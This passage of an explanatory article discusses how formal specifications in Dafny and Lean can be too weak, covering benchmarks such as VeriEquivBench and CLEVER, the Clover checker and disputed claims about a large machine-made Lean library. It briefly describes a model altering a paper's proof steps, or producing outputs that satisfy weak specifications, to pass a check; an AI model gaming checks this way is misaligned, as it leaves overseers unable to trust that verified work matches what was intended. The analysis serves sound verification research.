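The theorem also does not explain the two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, since neither involves an undefined object. Bastounis and colleagues give a simpler explanation. If the only test of success is a Lean proof of the main theorem, a model can use the paper as a guide and change any step. Where the written argument is wrong, the model has to change it to succeed. A developer who wants the argument checked could state each numbered lemma separately in Lean and require the final proof to use them. Someone would still have to compare the lemmas with the paper, but a change from m + 4 to m + 5 would be much easier to see.

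### A sorting program that returns nothing

Specifications for programs can be too weak in the same way as the Goldbach statement. Dafny should accept this sorting method:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the output is in order, and an empty list satisfies it because no two of its elements are out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this answer but still allows [0, 0, 0] for the input [3, 1, 2]. Also requiring the same set of values still allows [1, 1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3]. The condition `multiset(b) == multiset(a)` rules out all of these answers because it requires every value to occur equally often in both lists. Together with the ordering condition, it leaves exactly one possible output for each input.

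A programmer may also leave behaviour unspecified on purpose, as when lean-zip's round-trip theorem leaves out the compressed format. A tool can detect that several outputs satisfy a specification, but not whether the author intended this.

### Does the specification determine the output?

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, try to catch weak specifications by requiring a proof in both directions. Ordinary verification proves that the program's output satisfies the specification. The extra proof must show that no other output would satisfy it.

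Their example is a method Max that returns the larger of a and b, but whose specification guarantees only that the result is at least a. A second Dafny method takes an arbitrary value that is at least a, calls Max, and asserts that the two values are equal. For a = 2 and b = 3, the arbitrary value could be 2 while Max returns 3, so the assertion fails. The check would reject the weak Sort specification for the same reason.

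Dafny uses only the postcondition of Max at the call, so the second check, as printed, tests whether the specification allows only one output, not what the code of Max does. This test is useful but too strict for some good specifications. The earlier BinarySearch may return any position where the key occurs. In the array [5, 5], both 0 and 1 are right answers for the key 5, so the BinarySearch specification would fail this test.

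Dafny can also fail to prove a true equality. Two ordered lists with the same values are the same list, but proving this takes induction, and Dafny would probably need hints. As the method is described, a specification that begins with "requires false", which no input can satisfy, would pass both checks.

A bigger limitation is that the program and the specification can reflect the same misunderstanding. If a user wants names in alphabetical order and the model writes both the code and the specification for reverse order, the two match. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step in which a model translates the specification back into plain language for the user to confirm. In their experiments, another model took the user's place.

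The benchmark has 2,389 problems, mostly from the programming site LeetCode. Zeng and colleagues obtained strong specifications that passed the two-way check for only 161 problems, about 7%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of an older set of simple programs but none of these problems, even with four attempts at each. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The score also rejects specifications that allow several right answers and proofs that Dafny can't finish by itself, so a failure doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the task.

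### Comparing with a trusted version

A model's specification can be tested against a good one that someone has already written. CLEVER, the Lean benchmark mentioned earlier, keeps a human-written specification hidden and requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to it. Because the hidden specification doesn't come from the model, this test can catch a misunderstanding shared by the model's code and specification. But the test depends on the hidden specification being correct, and the audit by Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in half of CLEVER's entries. When the hidden specification is wrong, the test rejects a correct answer and accepts one with the same mistake.

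Other human-written specifications have similar faults. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 10% of the specifications in DafnySynthesis, an older benchmark, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. The method also does not help with a new program, since a developer who already had a trusted specification would use that specification.

Clover, an earlier project, needed no hidden answer. It used six checks to compare a program's code, its formal annotations and its ordinary-language description with one another. According to a summary by Loughridge and colleagues, Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs and rejected every incorrect one. The programs were short textbook examples, so the perfect rejection rate may not carry over to larger ones. The comparisons involving ordinary language are the ones that connect the formal text to what a person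 wanted, and Clover's developers acknowledged that these were weak.

Models are better at language now, but a case from 2026 suggests caution about using them as judges. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed the announcement. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any among them without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained.

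### Tests and human reading

Tests are a more independent check than another model's opinion if the expected answers come from outside the models. Zeng and colleagues have a model write a Python program from the specification alone, then run LeetCode's tests on it. If the specification omits something important, the program should fail. But a model that sees an ordering condition may guess that the task is sorting and supply the missing condition from memory.

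Testing the specification directly with wrong outputs is safer. The weak Sort specification wrongly accepts the empty list as an answer for [3, 1, 2]. The equivalent for a Lean theorem is to prove small facts about its definitions, such as that a supposed Goldbach pair for 20 adds up to 20. These tests cover only the cases someone thinks of, but one well-chosen case can expose a mistake that six kernels are not designed to detect.

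After that, someone has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading two lines, because experts have already checked Mathlib's definitions of numbers and powers. The Xena post describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof.

Another example in the post is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

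That is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could succeed. But if one definition were so broad that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would still be true and much easier to prove. A reader with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that are too broad.
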